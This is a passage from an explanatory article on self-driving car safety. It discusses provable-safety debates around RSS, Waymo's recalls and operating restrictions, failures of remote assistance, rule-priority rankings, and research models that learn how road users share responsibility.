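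Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Safety engineers traditionally work from the failure rates of known parts, such as brakes, but a self-driving car must also estimate the uncertainty in its own perception. Engineers can measure the uncertainty that comes from noise in familiar scenes. When something is unlike anything in the training data, the car must first detect that it is new, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee the car will do so. Predicting what dogs, toddlers and riders of new kinds of vehicle will do is just as uncertain.

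Manheim agreed with that as a general statement, but denied that it affects the narrower aim of building a car that does not cause accidents. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked this and renamed the post.

#### Which points hold up

The 2017 paper has rules for pedestrians, so Habryka was wrong to say at first that RSS ignores them. The rest of Habryka's objection holds even against the corrected wording, because a car with perfect sensors can still cause a crash if it overestimates its grip or applies the wrong rule. Manheim could make the claim true by assuming that the car does neither, but it would then be the long conditional statement that the proofs support, and a reader would have to check whether every condition holds on a real road.

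Manheim is right that no usable standard can hold a car responsible for everything that happens near it. A conditional guarantee can also be very useful, as RSS's guarantee for following another car is.

Manheim's weakest reply is that the open world does not affect the narrower aim. The Cruise car did not cause the first impact, but it dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in circumstances its designers had not prepared it for. The car caused that injury, so Dietterich's objection applies to the narrower aim too. It may still be possible to know whether such cars are safe, since crash rates are evidence of how they perform on open roads.

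Another reader expected the verified code around the neural network either to restrict the network so much that the car drove badly, or to let through actions that nobody had proved safe. Manheim answered that complying with most of RSS comes down to limiting speed, which is easy to check. That answer is fair for a single lane, but the school-bus case supports the reader, because a speed check would let the car pass the bus slowly.

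Dietterich also recommended Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organisation has to maintain by watching for near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. The biggest threats to this are often budget cuts and staff turnover. The school-bus recall is an example of this process. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first incident on 22 September 2025, and engineers found the cause in October. The cars kept driving during the eight weeks it took to get the new software onto all of them, which was done by 17 November.

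### Restricting where the car drives

A company can keep its cars away from situations they can't handle. Before Waymo had a permanent fix for floods, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. In November 2026 it imposed a larger restriction and stopped using freeways in every market, although the DMV's order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The areas affected were the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

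This works quickly and requires no new theory. Its main weakness is that somebody has to know in advance which places and times to avoid. Waymo could add planned roadworks to its maps, as it did after the spring incidents, but it can't map in advance a lane that a crew closes after a crash. Dividing a car's operating conditions into small domains has the same limit, because the car must still detect when it has left one.

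Restrictions also cost the company business, so it may resist them. After counting 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed its stopped buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo not to drive while children were being picked up or dropped off. Five of the incidents came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the fixes were sufficient.

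New Californian rules also let emergency officials send an electronic order directing a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should help at a fire, once an official has arrived and sent the order. A car at 40 mph can travel more than 2 kilometres in those two minutes.

### Stopping and asking a person

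When a car is uncertain, it can fall back on a cautious default, usually slowing down or stopping, and ask a person for help. This covers some situations that nobody anticipated, because the car only needs to detect that something is unusual. Waymo's June update for construction zones partly took this approach. It made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, and allowed more remote help if a car entered one.

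No single default is safe everywhere. Stopping was right for the Cruise car, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway may cause a crash, and one that stops in front of a fire station may delay the engines. A developer who writes different defaults for different places is again writing a list of scenarios, and the car can pick the wrong one.

Remote help works only if a person correctly sees what the car could not. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered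 "No", and the car drove past the bus.

By then Waymo had recalled and updated its software. The car behaved correctly until it sent a request for help, so the remote worker made this outcome worse. A developer could bar remote workers from overruling a detected stop arm, but then nobody could free a car that had mistaken an advertisement for a stop arm.

Many cars may also need help at the same moment, as they did in the power cut. If 500 cars each send a question at once, and ten people can each answer one question a minute, the last car waits 50 minutes. The same ten people might have little to do on an ordinary day, so a company that staffs for the average will be short of people in an emergency. California Insider reports that the state now requires companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, but this doesn't ensure that stranded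 cars get answers as fast.

The greatest difficulty, which Dietterich raised, is that a default applies only if the car's software detects its own uncertainty. Nothing prompted the cars that failed to recognise a construction zone to slow down or call anyone, and the Cruise car pulled over because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. If engineers make the software flag uncertainty more readily, it will catch more of these cases, but the car will also stop unnecessarily more often.

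### Ranking the rules

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Developers can prepare for this by ranking the rules, so that the car breaks the least important one it can. RSS includes a short ranking of this kind, since a car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash but may not cause another crash to avoid one. A longer ranking might put not hitting people first, not hitting vehicles second, obeying signs and road markings third, and making progress last.

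To choose between two plans, the software compares them on the first rule and moves to the next only if they tie. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and a solid line separates the car from a clear lane beside it. Waiting and crossing the line both avoid a collision. Crossing breaks the third rule, on road markings, while waiting breaks only the fourth, on progress, so the car waits until somebody tows the lorry away. If the developer puts progress above road markings, the car gets past, but it will also cross solid lines to overtake slow traffic. The right order depends on the situation, so the developer needs exceptions again.

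Two of Waymo's recalls show how much the order of priorities matters. The school-bus remedy stopped the cars from ranking the duty not to hold up other vehicles above the duty to stay stopped for the bus. The June freeway remedy gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards. The filings don't explain how Waymo's software represents priorities, so they aren't evidence about written rankings in particular. A written ranking would at least have let an outsider read the order and question it before the cars drove. But no fixed order of the two school-bus duties is obviously right when an ambulance is stuck behind a car stopped for a school bus.

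If any chance of hitting a person outweighs everything ranked below it, the car can never set off, because driving always carries some chance of hitting someone. The developer therefore has to choose a level of risk small enough to ignore, and the car's behaviour then depends on that threshold as much as on the ranking. The ranking also can't protect against a harm it leaves out.

### Learning responsibility from data

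Researchers have tried to learn from traffic who should give way to whom, instead of writing it down as rules. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) define a road user's responsibility as how far they depart from their preferred behavior to keep everyone safe. Responsibility defined this way comes in degrees, whereas RSS usually either assigns a duty to respond or doesn't.

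The method gives each road user a weight γ, which is high if departing from their wishes is costly for them. Suppose two cars are approaching a junction, and between them they must give up 3 m/s² of acceleration to avoid a collision. If the first gives up x and the second y, the software chooses the values that minimise

γ₁x² + γ₂y², where x + y = 3.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first car gives up 0.6 m/s² and the second 2.4 m/s², so the second carries most of the responsibility. The paper's full formula has more terms and handles several road users at once. A neural network estimates a range of likely weights from the last three seconds of movement. During training, the researchers compared the resulting accelerations with what the drivers actually did.

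The researchers used five minutes of drone recordings from one busy junction. Nobody can label the true responsibility in such a recording, so they tested the model on how well it predicted where the cars would be over the next second. A prediction counted as a miss if it was ever off by more than a metre. Five versions of the model missed in 8.7 to 10.1 percent of cases. When the researchers assumed that all drivers did as they wished, the miss rate was 49.3 percent. A similar network that predicted the accelerations directly, without modelling responsibility, missed in 1.27 percent of cases.

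The model therefore captures part of how drivers share the work of avoiding each other, but it loses considerable accuracy in doing so. In one example it gave more responsibility to the car that had arrived last, which matches most people's intuition. Two of the five versions learned to split responsibility equally in every scene, because most cars in the recording were driving at a steady speed. With 32 samples, the model took about 0.46 seconds to produce its result, longer than the 0.3-second response time in the examples so far.

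In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (November 2026) used a different measure of responsibility in training. They simulated cars joining a main road from a slip road, with a learning program controlling about half the vehicles. For each controlled car, another model predicted how other vehicles might react to its action and averaged the worst quarter of the outcomes. The car was responsible for any danger beyond what a safer way of driving would have created. Training then required larger corrections from cars with more responsibility.

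The table shows results from 300 test runs per method in dense traffic. Safe-MAA2C, an earlier learning method, had the fewest crashes among the existing methods. The planning controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, completed the most merges.

| Method | Every car merged, no crash | At least one crash | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARGO | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |
| CARGO with responsibility shared equally | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |
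| Safe-MAA2C | 18.0% | 10.7% | 21.1 m/s |
| Planning controller | 18.7% | 45.0% | 21.8 m/s |

Working out who created the danger mainly helped the cars make progress. When Teng and colleagues split responsibility equally instead, crashes rose only from 14 runs to 20, but successful runs fell by more than half. Even with the full method, the cars crashed in one run out of 21, and in about 64 percent of runs they neither crashed nor finished merging. These results are far from good enough for real roads, and the simulated human drivers only followed standard formulas with small random variations.

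The cars also use the model that assigns responsibility only during training. After a crash, an investigator could not check a car's driving against the model, as they could with RSS, unless somebody ran it again on the recording.

Both projects study how moving road users avoid one another, so neither helps a car that encounters a flood. A model that learns from traffic also picks up people's bad habits. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin while its stop arms were out, and a model trained on that street would learn that drivers there don't wait for school buses.
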